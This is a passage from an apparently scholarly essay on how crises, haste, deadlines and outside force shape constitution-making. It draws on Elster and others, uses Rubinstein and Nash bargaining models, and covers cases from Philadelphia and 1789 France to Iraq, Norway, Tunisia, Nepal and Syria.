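Framers also bring their memories of the regime that has just fallen. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, in *A Constitution Between Past and Future* (2008), argues that people who draft constitutions look to the past even more than to the future, because they cannot know the future and often owe their seats to what they did in the recent crisis. She describes them as improvising and full of doubt, using history to steady themselves. Tocqueville again supports the point, writing that in public life he was constantly unsure what it was best to do each day. An assembly may well contain both hesitant framers like Scheppele's and exalted ones like Elster's Norwegians.

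The delegates who met in Bonn in 1948 to write a constitution for West Germany were determined to avoid another Hitler. They suspected that the Weimar constitution of 1919 had helped him to power, so they left out the president's emergency powers and let parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor. Under Weimar, Nazis and Communists had voted together to bring down governments they could never have agreed to replace. Elster comments that nothing in the Germany of 1948–49 required the rule about electing a successor. Some young Germans complained at the time of "old men making an old constitution".

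The delegate Theodor Heuss thought his colleagues were unfair to Weimar. He blamed its failure much more on nationalist fantasies and attempts to bring back the monarchy than on the wording of any article. The Bonn constitution has lasted, but Scheppele warns against giving its design all the credit. She thinks it may matter more whether people who have just been through turmoil are willing to treat the new institutions as real.

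Reacting against the past can also lead framers into serious mistakes. Horowitz, in *Constitution-Making* (2006), recalls that the Philadelphia delegates had unhappy memories of the British Crown and leaned toward a weak executive run by several people. Gouverneur Morris and James Wilson changed the other delegates' minds by pointing to New York, where a single governor had worked well.

Nobody played that role in Iraq in 2005. Saddam Hussein's highly centralized state had oppressed Kurds and Shia. Their representatives wrote a constitution that created one of the loosest federations in the world, against the wishes of Sunnis, who wanted a strong central government. Horowitz believes the process widened the divide between the groups and helped fuel violence in Sunni areas.

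The framers in Philadelphia and Baghdad had good reasons to fear concentrated power, but replacing a bad institution with its opposite does not necessarily produce a good one. Drafting to prevent a repeat of the past is most useful when framers have correctly identified what went wrong, when it could happen again, and when the country's main groups remember it similarly. It is a poor guide when the old institution was not to blame, or when protecting one group from a repeat of the past harms another.

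Elster connects this habit with the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. The habit does not require strong emotion, because recent disasters come to mind easily even when people are calm. A crisis does, however, supply more of them.

### The case for passion

Madison argued in *The Federalist 49* that danger held back the passions most hostile to agreement. Some of Elster's own evidence supports Madison. Anger at Britain united thirteen American colonies in 1774, when their diverging interests would otherwise have kept them apart. After 1789, the French assembly redrew the map of France, a reform that many people had recognized as necessary but privileged groups had blocked for years. The Comte de Clermont-Tonnerre told his fellow deputies, "It is not in calm times that one can take uniform measures."

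Bentham even thought that great crises brought out great virtues. Tocqueville was less optimistic, writing that a person facing danger rises well above his usual level or sinks well below it. He gave the Philadelphia convention as an example of rising. His claim is weaker than Madison's. If Tocqueville is right, danger makes the quality of constitution-making more variable and could leave the average unchanged or lower it.

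In *The Political Psychology of Publius* (2020), Elster believes that the framers at the Philadelphia convention were afraid, and he doubts the common view that reason guided them in limiting the interest and passion of others. Indebted farmers in Massachusetts had recently taken up arms in Shays' Rebellion, and Jefferson complained that the convention had been "too much impressed" by it. Elster thinks this fear of the people produced a Senate and a presidency that restrain majorities too much. He acknowledges that few scholars agree with him and that he is not a professional historian. Even if he is right about how fear affected the text, Madison could be right that danger brought the delegates together, because people who feel threatened can agree with one another at the expense of those they fear.

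The political scientist Nathan Brown (2008), in *Reason, Interest, Rationality, and Passion in Constitution Drafting*, questions the ideal behind these arguments. He observes that most liberal constitutionalists now admit that passion and bargaining are inevitable, but few do more than grudgingly accept them. He also thinks that, in practice, reason is easily confused with interest, and passion with rationality. He doubts that reason could achieve all that constitutional theorists expect of it, even if scholars could tell them apart.

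Elster's own work illustrates the confusion. In May 1791 the French framers voted unanimously to bar themselves from the next legislature. The 1995 essay attributes the vote to reason overcoming institutional interest, and the 2015 paper attributes it to enthusiasm mixed with other motives. *Clearing and Strengthening* suggests that many deputies feared looking selfish. These explanations are compatible, since several hundred people voted and their motives could have differed, but they show how freely one can assign motives when only a vote and some memoirs survive.

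Framers can also misjudge their own interests. Hungary's Communists accepted a mixed electoral system in 1989 because they expected to do well in the districts decided by majority vote, but most of their successes came from the proportional part, which their opponents had insisted on. Poor judgment in a new political situation is therefore not always a sign of strong emotion. Framers may calculate and still get it wrong because nobody has the information needed to judge well.

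In *Constitutional Sentiments*, the Hungarian legal scholar András Sajó gives emotion a more positive role, arguing that feelings such as fear and compassion help to shape constitutional rights and institutions. People who have lived in fear of arbitrary arrest have a strong motive to write protections against it, while a framer who felt nothing about such abuses might not see why they needed a clause. But fear, at least of the calculating kind, may also have contributed to Norway's clause against Jesuits. Framers still need to check whether what they fear is really dangerous, and Elster worries that strong emotion interferes with their ability to do so.

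### Elster's revised aim, and what is left of the paradox

Elster previously held that a constitutional process should follow reason and eliminate passion and interest as far as possible. In *Clearing and Strengthening*, he does "not exactly repudiate" this view but says the matter is more complicated. He now takes reason to include well-informed beliefs as well as impartial aims. He also accepts that passion can be useful, and that group interests can be legitimate if everyone may plead their own. He gives more weight to "cold" errors, which occur without emotion, such as unrealistic planning. His goal is now to reduce the influence of passion, interest and bias as far as possible "and as far as desirable".

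Elster's view has changed most clearly on interests. He still wants to keep framers' personal financial interests out of constitution-making. But if Catholics and Protestants want different things, there may be no public interest that settles the matter, and the best a process can offer is fair bargaining.

He divides passion into emotions that framers bring with them and emotions that the process creates. Procedures cannot remove the emotions framers bring but may stop them from escalating. Germany's framers met in Weimar in 1919 to get away from the fighting in Berlin, and Ecuador's worked in a small village in 2007–2008, with police roadblocks to keep out visitors without permits. Closed sessions can reduce the vanity that comes from speaking to an audience.

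However, Elster thinks the French deputies might not have broken with the past if they had met behind closed doors. He concedes that the good effects of a passionate audience are too unpredictable to plan for. His advice is therefore still mostly about containing passion, even though he no longer regards all of it as harmful.

The later 2015 paper treats passion as both necessary and harmful. Elster says it follows logically that the process will tend to be flawed, and he offers no separate evidence. But both premises are only tendencies, and tendencies weaken when combined. For example, if strong passion were present in 80 percent of cases and distorted important beliefs in 80 percent of those, 64 percent of processes would be affected. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

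Calm assemblies also make mistakes, since they too have interests, prejudices and vanity, and can overreact to the last disaster. Finding out what crisis adds would require comparing crisis assemblies with calm ones, but Elster has only one clear case of a calm success, Sweden. The psychological part of the first paradox therefore holds only in a weaker form. Crises plausibly make framers more likely to misjudge risks and vote out of fear, but these errors do not always damage the constitution, and some of the passions behind them help get it written.

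The errors are most serious when they end up in the constitution. In 1848 the French framers let voters elect the president directly. Many of them expected Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, to win and feared he would stage a coup. On the last day of debate they added an article that made it high treason for a president to dissolve the assembly and automatically removed him from office if he tried. Elster regards their trust in this article as wishful thinking. Bonaparte won the election, and in 1851 he dissolved the assembly and took power.

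## Drafting against the clock

Strong emotion makes people want to act at once, but framers in a crisis often have sober reasons to hurry too. A foreign army may be approaching, or the old government may have stopped working. Elster distinguishes these two kinds of haste. He defines urgency as a preference for acting now rather than later, which can lead people to decide before they need to. When time really is short, deciding with little information can be rational, but either kind of haste may harm the constitution.

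### How long it usually takes

Ginsburg and colleagues drew a random sample of 150 from the 806 national constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005, and could date the start and end of the process for 148 of them. The process took an average of 16 months, with a standard deviation of 22 months and a median of 10 months.

A standard deviation larger than the average points to a lopsided distribution, since a bell curve with these figures would make nearly a quarter of the durations negative. Most cases must sit at the short end, while a few very long ones pull the average up. The median of ten months is therefore a better guide to the typical case, and about half of all constitutions took that long or less.

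The military government of Myanmar spent 17 years on its 2008 constitution, which came too late for the sample. Adding it would raise the average by more than a month and leave the median almost unchanged. Romania may hold the record for speed. A new cabinet took office there on 12 February 1938 and announced that it would appoint a commission to draft a constitution. The text, which introduced a royal dictatorship, appeared on 21 February. Romanians voted on it orally and under a state of siege on 24 February, and the king promulgated it three days later.

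Ginsburg and colleagues have the impression that very fast and very slow drafting processes both occur mostly in undemocratic countries. A very fast process gives the public no time to organize, and a very slow one continues after the public has stopped paying attention.

Framers have even less than ten months to write, because the count often starts when a government announces a new constitution or voters elect the drafting body, and usually ends with promulgation. In Japan in 1946, the whole process took eight months, but a small group of American officials wrote the basic draft in little over a week.

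In *Duration of the constitution-making process as an indicator of post-constitutional political uncertainty* (2023), Aydin-Cakir used somewhat different start dates and only constitutions adopted since 1945. For 164 of them, the process still took about 15 months on average, ranging from one month to 72.

### Less information, fewer people

Framers in a hurry have to decide with less information. In 1774 the First Continental Congress, where the American colonies coordinated their resistance to Britain, gave each colony one vote, recording that it lacked the information to work out how important each one was. Elster thinks it would have been irrational to stop and collect it. But the Articles of Confederation kept this temporary rule, and in 1787 Delaware sent its delegates to Philadelphia with instructions not to give up its equal vote. Elster and his fellow editors argue in *Introducing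 Constituent Assemblies* (2018) that this instruction may have decided the fight over giving every state the same number of senators.

Haste also leaves less time to check how clauses work together. The Weimar assembly deliberated for six months in 1919, amid violence at home and pressure from abroad, while also passing ordinary laws. Article 48 of its constitution let the president take emergency measures, which parliament could suspend, but Article 25 let him dissolve parliament. A president could therefore respond to a vote against his measures with a dissolution, as Paul von Hindenburg did in July 1930. Elster believes a calmer assembly might have noticed the problem. That is plausible, although an assembly with more time might still have trusted future presidents not to abuse the two powers together.

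Most framers are also new to the job. Horowitz points out that they will not do it again, and that hardly anyone records what they learned, so the next group repeats their mistakes. Beginners in a hurry have little chance of noticing these mistakes on their own.

Tight deadlines also mean that fewer people have a say. Kosovo's framers knew that once they declared independence, they would have 120 days to adopt a constitution and much other legislation. According to Ginsburg and Bisarya's *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, the framers did most of the drafting in secret beforehand, partly because of this deadline and partly because foreign governments had not yet agreed to independence. The public could comment only after the declaration in February 2008, when a draft went online. The process went fairly smoothly because the rival politicians all wanted independence and knew that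 speed would help them get it.

Iraq's politicians had no such common goal in 2005. A temporary law required them to produce a draft by 15 August. Most Sunni Arabs had boycotted the January election, so the original drafting committee of 55 had only two Sunni Arab members. Fifteen more joined around the start of July, which left them about six weeks. Gunmen killed one of them on 19 July, and the others stayed away for several days.

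The temporary law allowed the assembly to ask for six more months, but the United States pressed the Iraqis to keep to the timetable. In August, Shia and Kurdish party leaders took the disputed questions out of the committee and settled them largely among themselves. They missed the deadline anyway, and the assembly heard the text on 28 August over the objections of the Sunni negotiators. More time might not have produced an agreement, because the two sides were far apart on federalism. But the Shia and Kurdish leaders stopped negotiating with the Sunni members when those talks had barely begun.

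### Who can afford to wait

Haste harms some parties more than others. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model shows how much this can matter. Two parties divide something worth 1. The first proposes a split. If the second accepts, the talks end. Otherwise the second makes a proposal in the next round, and they keep alternating without limit. Each party has a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that it keeps after one round's delay. A party with a factor of 0.9 loses a tenth of the value by waiting one round, and a party with a factor of 0.5 loses half.

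Call the two factors d1 and d2. Let x be what party 1 gets when it proposes, and y what party 2 gets when it proposes. Party 2 can refuse an offer and get y one round later, which is worth d2 × y to it now. Party 1 has to offer that much, so it keeps x = 1 − d2 × y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1 × x. Putting the second equation into the first gives the formula that Vidal presents in *Rubenstein Bargaining Solution*:

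x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2)

| First proposer's factor (d1) | Responder's factor (d2) | First proposer's share (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |

Two patient parties split the value almost evenly. If only the responder is impatient, its share falls from 47 percent to 9 percent. An impatient proposer facing a patient responder gets only 18 percent, so going first does not make up for being in a hurry. When both are impatient, the proposer gets two-thirds, so a crisis that puts equal pressure on everyone still favors whoever has a draft ready.

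In the model, the parties always agree in the first round because both can work out what they would lose by waiting. A quick, smooth negotiation may therefore be one where the weaker party knew it could not hold out.

Real people are less calculating than the model assumes. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* had players with unequal discount factors bargain, and found that fairness and learning affected the results as well as rationality. Players tended to refuse very unequal offers, so a proposer would probably struggle to get 91 percent. Constitutional talks also tend to involve more than two parties, who may not know how long the others can hold out.

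The model also assumes that neither party can proceed without the other. A party gains little from being willing to wait if the others do not need its agreement. In Iraq, the Shia and Kurdish leaders had enough votes in the assembly to proceed without the Sunni negotiators.

### Japan and Norway

General Douglas MacArthur, who led the occupation of Japan, wanted a draft constitution in place before an Allied commission with authority over the matter began work in late February 1946. His staff started writing on 4 February and gave the Japanese government a draft on 13 February. Several were lawyers, but none specialized in constitutional law. Beate Sirota, who was 22, searched Tokyo's libraries for foreign constitutions to work from, then drafted the clauses on women's equality.

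Japanese politicians spent the following months responding to this American text. Parliament made some changes, such as adding a right to a minimum standard of living, but kept the basic structure. Ginsburg and colleagues expect early participants in constitution-making generally to have disproportionate influence, because they set the agenda and later participants tend to leave much of a draft alone. The speed of the drafting shut out most Japanese, but the resulting constitution was workable, and Japan went more than seventy years without amending it.

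Norway's framers in 1814 were racing an army, which is why Elster's study of them is titled *A Race against Time* (2018). According to the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, the Treaty of Kiel had given Norway to Sweden in January, but the Swedish crown prince, Carl Johan, was still on the continent fighting Napoleon and could not yet come to claim it. The Danish prince Christian Frederik led the revolt against the treaty. He first wanted to proclaim himself absolute ruler by right of inheritance, but this idea found little support, and at a meeting with influential Norwegians on 16 February he agreed to stand for election as king instead.

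The 112 members of the constituent assembly met at Eidsvoll on 11 April and adopted a constitution on 17 May, a little over five weeks later. International IDEA's *Norways Enduring Constitution* (2014) judges that Norway's troops would have been no match for the Swedish army in a direct fight, so the framers had good reason to hurry.

The framers saved time by leaving most of the writing to a committee of 15. According to the University of Bergen, the assembly adopted 80 of the committee's 115 sections unchanged. On 12 April it adopted a rule against discussing any subject that had not been announced the day before, but four days later it took up a proposal and passed it the same day, although several speakers objected. The assembly also had no rule for tied votes, and Ammann (2019) notes in *Book Review* that it had to invent one during the crucial vote on independence.

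Elster thinks the race kept the framers from learning about the situation abroad, although wishful thinking may also have made them feel less need to know. Importantly, Britain had promised to support Sweden's claim. But if they had waited to learn this, they might have had no constitution to defend when Carl Johan returned.

He did return, and a short war followed that summer. According to the Royal Court of Norway, Christian Frederik gave up the throne in the Convention of Moss of 14 August, and Sweden let most of the constitution stand. By then Sweden was also in a hurry, because the great powers were about to meet in Vienna and Carl Johan wanted to settle Norway's future before they could reopen the question. Replacing the Norwegians' finished text would have taken time.

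Haste therefore helped the Norwegians against an outsider, although it made their deliberations worse. In Iraq, the deadline mainly weakened one group of Iraqis relative to the others.

### Eight months in Egypt, two years in Tunisia

Egypt and Tunisia are useful to compare because they started from similar positions. Uprisings drove out a long-serving ruler in each country in early 2011. Islamist parties then won the most seats without a majority, about 42 percent in Egypt and 41 percent in Tunisia, and their secular rivals deeply distrusted them. By Aydin-Cakir's count, Egypt's 2012 constitution took eight months to write, and Tunisia's 2014 constitution took 24.

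Egypt lost part of its eight months when a court dissolved the first constituent assembly in April 2012. The assembly that wrote the text began only in June. In November President Mohamed Morsi gave himself sweeping powers until a new constitution was in force, and 29 of the assembly's 100 members resigned. Morsi had also given the assembly two more months, but the constitutional court was due to consider within days whether to dissolve it too. Rather than use the extra time, the members approved more than 230 articles in one long session that ended on the morning of 30 November.

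Tunisia's assembly published its first draft in August 2012 and discussed it for two days with more than 300 civil society representatives. After a second draft in December, committee members held 44 meetings with citizens and collected more than 2,500 suggestions. The third draft left out proposals from the public and the secular parties, which set off protests. Ennahda, the leading Islamist party, then agreed to a commission where the parties could settle the most disputed points.

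Aydin-Cakir checks both constitutions for seven features that protect judges, such as rules on their tenure. Tunisia's had all seven and Egypt's had four.

The extra time probably helped. Aydin-Cakir cites interviews by Jermanova, who found that regular contact made members of the Tunisian assembly less prejudiced against their rivals. But nobody had planned for the process to take so long. Ginsburg and Bisarya recount that the body preparing the election had tried to commit the assembly to finishing within a year. Once elected, the assembly decided that its mandate would last until it adopted a constitution. That decision gave its opponents an argument against it, and by 2013 some were campaigning to dissolve it. The assassination of one of its members, Mohamed Brahmi, in July then stopped its work for months. Four civil society organizations, including the main trade union federation, brokered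 an agreement to end the deadlock.

Events in Egypt may also have made Tunisia's Islamists more willing to compromise. Egypt's army overthrew Morsi in the same month that Brahmi died, and Ennahda had reason to fear a similar fate. If the Tunisians had finished their constitution within a year, they would have done so before the coup, so they benefited from the long process partly by luck.

Neither constitution lasted. The Egyptian army suspended Morsi's after about six months, and President Kais Saied replaced Tunisia's in 2022.

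Aydin-Cakir also compared the most recent constitutions of 140 countries and found that those that took longer to make tended to have more written protections for judicial independence. For an average country where the executive led the process and voters ratified the text, the estimated chance of a high level of protection was 24 percent if the process took one month and almost 60 percent if it took five years. However, the statistical model fits the data only slightly better than one with no explanatory variables, and courts with written protections may not be independent in practice.

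It is also unclear whether taking longer in itself improves a constitution. Aydin-Cakir treats a long process as a sign that power is widely shared, since many groups with similar strength need longer to agree. Such groups also have more reason to want independent courts, because each of them may soon be out of power. If this explanation is right, a ruler who can dictate the text would not write a better one by taking longer. Myanmar's generals took 17 years to produce a constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military.

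### Deadlines, and seven years in Nepal

Despite his worries about haste, Elster recommends giving constituent assemblies a time limit so that no group can get its way by stalling. If everyone believes the limit will hold, being able to wait forever is no longer an advantage, though other advantages take its place.

Suppose that both parties in Rubinstein's model have a discount factor of 0.9, that only two rounds remain, and that both get nothing if they fail to agree. The party that makes the final offer can demand everything. Getting everything next round is worth 0.9 now, so the other party has to offer it 90 percent in the first round and keeps only 10 percent, although both are equally patient. If failure would instead leave existing arrangements in place, a party that likes those arrangements can insist on at least what it already gets from them.

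A deadline therefore works best when no major party wants to miss it. In South Africa in the 1990s, the African National Congress pushed for a fast timetable and the governing National Party wanted a slower one, but Ginsburg and Bisarya report that neither wanted to be blamed for spoiling the process. It also helped that, before the constituent assembly was elected, negotiators had settled many of the hardest questions in an interim constitution, a temporary basic law that governs while framers write a final one. Deadlines can also be too short to be believable. Libya at first allowed only four months, missed the deadline, and then kept drafting with no end in sight.

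Nepal had an interim constitution too, but it left the most contentious questions to the constituent assembly that voters elected in 2008, two years after the end of a civil war. The assembly had two years to finish. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* says it extended its own term four times, while Ginsburg and Bisarya count two extensions before the Supreme Court refused another. The parties learned from the extensions that they could miss a deadline without losing much, and each tried to hold out against compromise longer than the others. In May 2012 the assembly's term ended without a constitution. Mara Malagodi attributes the failure to delay and infighting that led to "an irrevocable loss of the constitutional moment".

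Nepal elected a second constituent assembly in 2013, with a very different balance of parties. It also made slow progress until an earthquake killed nearly 9,000 people in April 2015. Leaders of the largest parties reached a deal in June, gave the public two days in July to comment on a draft, and had a constitution by 20 September. Ginsburg and Bisarya think the earthquake helped the majority push the deal through, but they cite an assembly member who says it did not make the deal more accommodating. Groups in the southern plains objected to the new provincial boundaries, and dozens of people died in the protests.

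Nepal delayed for years and then rushed at the end, so it got little benefit from the long process. Its experience shows that framers may spend extra time waiting for someone else to give way instead of consulting people or gathering information. A faster process might not have done better, though, because a country with so many ethnic and regional divisions might have struggled to agree at any speed.

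### Adopting now, starting later

Elster's proposal to delay a constitution's entry into force helps only if framers realize that they do not know who will hold power by then. In 2010 Georgia's parliament passed constitutional changes that would move power from the president to the prime minister in 2013. Despite the three-year delay, the people behind the reform were convinced, according to Ginsburg and Bisarya, that President Mikheil Saakashvili's party would win the next election. The party lost in 2012 to a coalition that had existed for only six months.

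A country can also gain time for drafting by governing itself under temporary rules. India governed itself under an adapted version of a 1935 British statute until its own constitution took full effect in 1950. This helps explain how its constituent assembly could take about three years and finish more than two years past its own deadline. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* attributes the delay to internal and external threats, whereas danger had sped up the drafting in Norway.

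But somebody has to write the temporary rules too, often at the height of the crisis. Syrian rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and their leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president the next month. On 2 March 2025 he appointed a committee of seven to draft a constitutional declaration, and he signed it on 13 March. The process was even faster than Romania's in 1938, although the Romanian text was not meant to be temporary.

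Syria needed rules quickly because its new rulers had suspended the old constitution. But the declaration provides for a five-year transition, which is a long time to be governed by a text that seven people wrote in 11 days. It guarantees freedom of opinion and of the press and makes Islamic jurisprudence the principal source of legislation. The president appoints the constitutional court and a third of the legislature, and chooses the committee that oversees the selection of the rest. The political wing of the Kurdish-led forces in the northeast rejected the declaration almost at once.

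In October 2025, local electoral colleges, not the general public, chose most of the legislature's other members. The authorities postponed the vote in the mainly Druze province of Suwayda and in Kurdish-controlled areas, so those seats stayed empty.

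## Troops, crowds and foreign powers as bargaining strength

Force can matter more than patience in constitutional talks. A party backed by an army may be able to go ahead without the others, or make it dangerous for them to refuse.

Besides troops, crowds and foreign powers, Elster counts police, terrorism and even electoral prospects as extra-political resources. In ordinary politics, a government can threaten to resign and legislators can threaten to obstruct a bill, but the political system both creates and limits those powers. In a crisis, the old limits may no longer hold and the new ones do not exist yet, so pressure from outside the assembly counts for more.

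### Arguing, trading votes and making threats

*L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (Elster, 2005), the French translation of a 1995 chapter, distinguishes two ways of reaching agreement. People argue by making claims they present as valid, and they bargain by making threats and promises, which work only if they are credible. A union and an employer can bargain over wages, but not over next year's inflation or tomorrow's weather. Workers who cannot legally strike can still take part in wage talks, where they rely on argument. Elster suggests that weak parties typically appeal to principle, while powerful ones bargain from strength.

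He also thinks arguing tends to produce fairer results, even when everyone is selfish. A powerful group that has to justify its demands in public needs an argument that does not match its own interest too closely, so it usually asks for less than it could have taken by force.

Vote-trading is a mild kind of bargaining, since the only threat is to withhold a vote. It works best when there are several issues and the parties care about them to different degrees. Spain's framers in 1978 made deals that linked the role of the Church, the autonomy of the provinces, and social and economic policy. In Czechoslovakia after 1989, the future of the federation mattered so much more than any other issue that there was little to trade.

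Vote-trading also depends on people keeping their word. Members of an ordinary legislature will need each other's votes again, but an assembly that meets only to write a constitution soon disbands. Elster thinks vote-trading is therefore harder to enforce in such an assembly, and probably less common. At Philadelphia, a committee worked out a compromise that gave the lower house the exclusive right to propose money bills, and the framers later went back on it.

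### How force changes a deal

The mathematician John Nash published a model in 1950 that shows how force can change an agreement without being used. In the model, two sides divide 100 units, and each has a fallback, which is what it would get if the talks failed. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as wasting nothing and treating identical sides identically. He proved that the only rule that meets them all is to choose the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks.

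If each side cares only about the size of its own share, this means that both get their fallback plus half of whatever is left. With fallbacks a and b, the first side gets:

a + (100 − a − b) / 2 = 50 + (a − b) / 2

If two sides are dividing 100 and both would get nothing without an agreement, each takes 50. Now suppose the first side could secure 40 by force, leaving the other with 10. Each side keeps what it would get without an agreement, and they split the remaining 50 equally, so the first ends up with 65 and the second with 35. The division changes even though neither side has made a new argument or used force.

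| First side's fallback | Second side's fallback | Split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| 40 | 10 | 65–35 |
| 40 | 40 | 50–50 |
| 20 | 10 | 55–45 |

Only the difference between the fallbacks affects the split. If the weaker side finds protection that raises its fallback to 40, the stronger side's advantage disappears. The stronger side's share can also shrink if it starts to doubt its soldiers. Suppose force would bring it 80 if the troops obeyed and nothing if they refused. With an even chance of obedience, its fallback is worth 40. If the chance drops to one in four, its fallback is worth 20, and its share of the deal falls from 65 to 55.

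### Threats and warnings

Carrying out a threat usually does some harm to the side that made it, and by then the threat has already failed to change the other side's behavior. A rational opponent may therefore conclude that the speaker is bluffing.

One solution is to give a warning instead of a threat. In Elster's usage, a threat states what the speaker will do, while a warning states what will happen regardless of what the speaker does. A union leader makes a threat by saying "I will call a strike" and gives a warning by saying "I won't be able to stop my members from striking." The employer may suspect that the leader could stop them, but the leader probably knows the members' mood better and could be telling the truth. A warning also sounds like a contribution to the discussion, so the speaker avoids looking like a bully.

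Writers disagree about how to distinguish a threat from a warning. Some call a statement a warning if the speaker would have a reason to carry out the action anyway. They would say that a householder who tells a burglar "leave or I'll call the police" is giving a warning. Elster would call it a threat because the householder decides whether to call.

Delegates at Philadelphia moved back and forth between threats and warnings. On 30 June 1787, in the dispute over each state's number of senators, Gunning Bedford of Delaware said that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". He added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone and was only describing a natural consequence. On 5 July, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that the country had to be united. "If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will,"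 he said, and he went on to mention the gallows.

Both sides then softened their remarks. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina explained that Morris had only been describing the likely results of anarchy. Bedford said he had never meant that small states would ask foreigners for help, only that foreign powers might find it in their interest to offer it.

The small states got equal votes in the Senate, but it is hard to say how much the talk of foreign allies contributed, since they also had principled arguments and firm instructions from home. Elster is more confident that threats mattered in the case of slavery. Southern delegates made little effort to defend it morally, but they threatened to leave the Union and got their way.

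### Rural violence before the convention

Violence had affected the convention before it met. Shays' Rebellion began in 1786, when farmers in western Massachusetts closed courts to stop creditors from taking their property. In January 1787, some of them marched on the federal arsenal at Springfield, where militiamen killed four with cannon fire. Congress had too little money to send an army, so wealthy Bostonians helped pay for one, which soon defeated the rebels.

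Delegates from five states had already called for a convention in September 1786, so the plan did not originate with the rebellion. But Congress did not endorse the idea until February 1787, and the unrest probably made hesitant politicians more willing to take part. Henry Knox, who was in charge of the confederation's small army, wrote to George Washington that the discontented might number 12,000 to 15,000 across New England and wanted to share out property. This was a warning in Elster's sense, and it seems to have been exaggerated.

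Nash's model does not describe this case well. The farmers had nobody in Philadelphia to bargain for them, and they had already been defeated by the time the delegates met. Their violence did not give them a better fallback, but it changed what the delegates wanted. The Constitution barred states from issuing paper money or impairing contracts, measures many debtors had hoped for, and let Congress call out the militia to suppress insurrections.

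French peasants did much better in August 1789, when their revolt was still going on and nobody knew whether the army would fight them.

### July 1789

The French assembly was sitting at Versailles, about 20 kilometers from Paris, and had declared that it represented the nation. In the first days of July, Louis XVI, whose difficulties with his army had begun the month before, brought more troops into the area. Elster says everyone understood the implied threat. The deputies had no soldiers but had a great deal of support in Paris.

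The Comte de Mirabeau, a nobleman who sat with the commoners, spoke about the troops on 8 July and asked how the people could fail to be upset when their only remaining hope was in danger. In a second speech, he said the troops might forget "they are soldiers by contract, and remember that by nature they are men". He also said that passion was contagious, and that the deputies' fear of looking weak might lead them to go too far.

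Mirabeau phrased all of these as warnings, speaking as if neither the soldiers nor the deputies could control themselves. But a soldier who heard that the army might disobey would also have learned that others might disobey with him. Elster calls this a self-fulfilling warning, somewhere between a warning and a threat. In the model, Mirabeau lowered the king's fallback by making the troops less reliable, or at least by making the king think they were.

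The Abbé Sieyès said he was speaking neither for nor against Mirabeau's motion. He merely recalled that deliberating assemblies, notably the Estates of Brittany, did not consider themselves free if there were troops within ten leagues (about 40 kilometers). A deputy could make this argument from precedent without mentioning Paris.

The assembly heard the king's reply on 11 July. He said the troops were there to control Paris, not to frighten the deputies. If the troops' presence was a problem, he would gladly move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons and go to Compiègne himself to stay in touch with it.

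This was a clever answer, because it gave the deputies what Sieyès had said assemblies needed. If they had only wanted to deliberate far from any soldiers, they could have accepted. But both towns were roughly 100 kilometers from Paris, so a Paris crowd could not easily follow the assembly there, while the king could send troops whenever he liked. Elster plausibly infers that the assembly could not accept an offer that would deprive it of the threat of the Paris crowd. The deputies also had other reasons to distrust the king, who dismissed his popular finance minister, Jacques Necker, on the same day.

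News of the dismissal set off riots in Paris. On 13 July, the assembly decided to send a delegation to ask the king to recall the troops, which it said were making the people more desperate. If he agreed, deputies would go to Paris to announce his decision and help restore order. They did not say what they would do if he refused. The next day a crowd captured the Bastille, a royal fortress and prison, and the king then agreed to send the troops away.

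The crowd saved the assembly and preserved the deputies' control over the constitution. But the deputies did not command the crowd, and within weeks it was putting pressure on them. At the end of August, the moderate Mounier rejected the radicals' offer of a deal on the royal veto, and the radicals threatened to mobilize public opinion against him. At about the same time, a large group set out from Paris for Versailles to oppose the veto. Historians disagree about whether radical deputies deliberately stirred up the city through their contacts in the press, though Elster finds it hard to believe that none of them thought of it.

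If they did, they were taking a risk, because nobody can control a crowd precisely. This is one reason Elster suspects that replacing threats with warnings does more harm than good. A speaker who wants his warning to be believed has an incentive to make it true, for example by angering his own supporters until he really cannot restrain them. There is also no reason to expect a fairer outcome, since some parties can give warnings more easily than others. A union leader can say that the members are out of control, but an employer can hardly say the same about a lockout.

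### Poland, France and Spain

In the Polish talks of early 1989, the Communist government controlled the police and the army, while the opposition movement Solidarity could call strikes and demonstrations. The Soviet Union took no part in the talks, but its army was stationed in Poland. As Elster recounts, the government's negotiators warned that the Soviets were likely to intervene if liberalization went too far. Neither side wanted an intervention, and the negotiators were careful not to threaten Solidarity with one.

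The two sides agreed to reserve 65 percent of the seats in the lower house for the Communists and their allies, and to let candidates compete freely for the other 35 percent and for a new Senate. They also created a presidency, which they expected the Communist leader, Wojciech Jaruzelski, to hold.

It is unclear whether the Soviets would have intervened. Elster thinks people could reasonably fear it until October 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev hinted in East Berlin that Communist leaders who resisted reform could not count on him. Even if the danger had passed by the spring, the warning worked because Solidarity could not safely test it. The advantage it gave the Communists did not last long. Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and all but one in the Senate. The Communists' allies then changed sides, and by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity.

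In France in 1958, a military revolt benefited Charles de Gaulle more than the officers who led it. In May, army officers and settlers took control in Algiers because they feared that a new government in Paris would negotiate with Algerian nationalists. Paratroopers then landed in Corsica, and there were plans to seize Paris. De Gaulle, who had been out of office for 12 years, neither commanded the rebels nor condemned them. He offered parliament a way to avoid a coup, though he had not threatened one himself.

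On 1 June 1958 parliament made de Gaulle prime minister, and two days later it authorized his government to draft a constitution and put it to a referendum. Parliament imposed some conditions, such as keeping the government answerable to it. The officers' revolt helped de Gaulle get a constitution with a much stronger executive. The officers had wanted to keep Algeria French, but de Gaulle accepted its independence in 1962.

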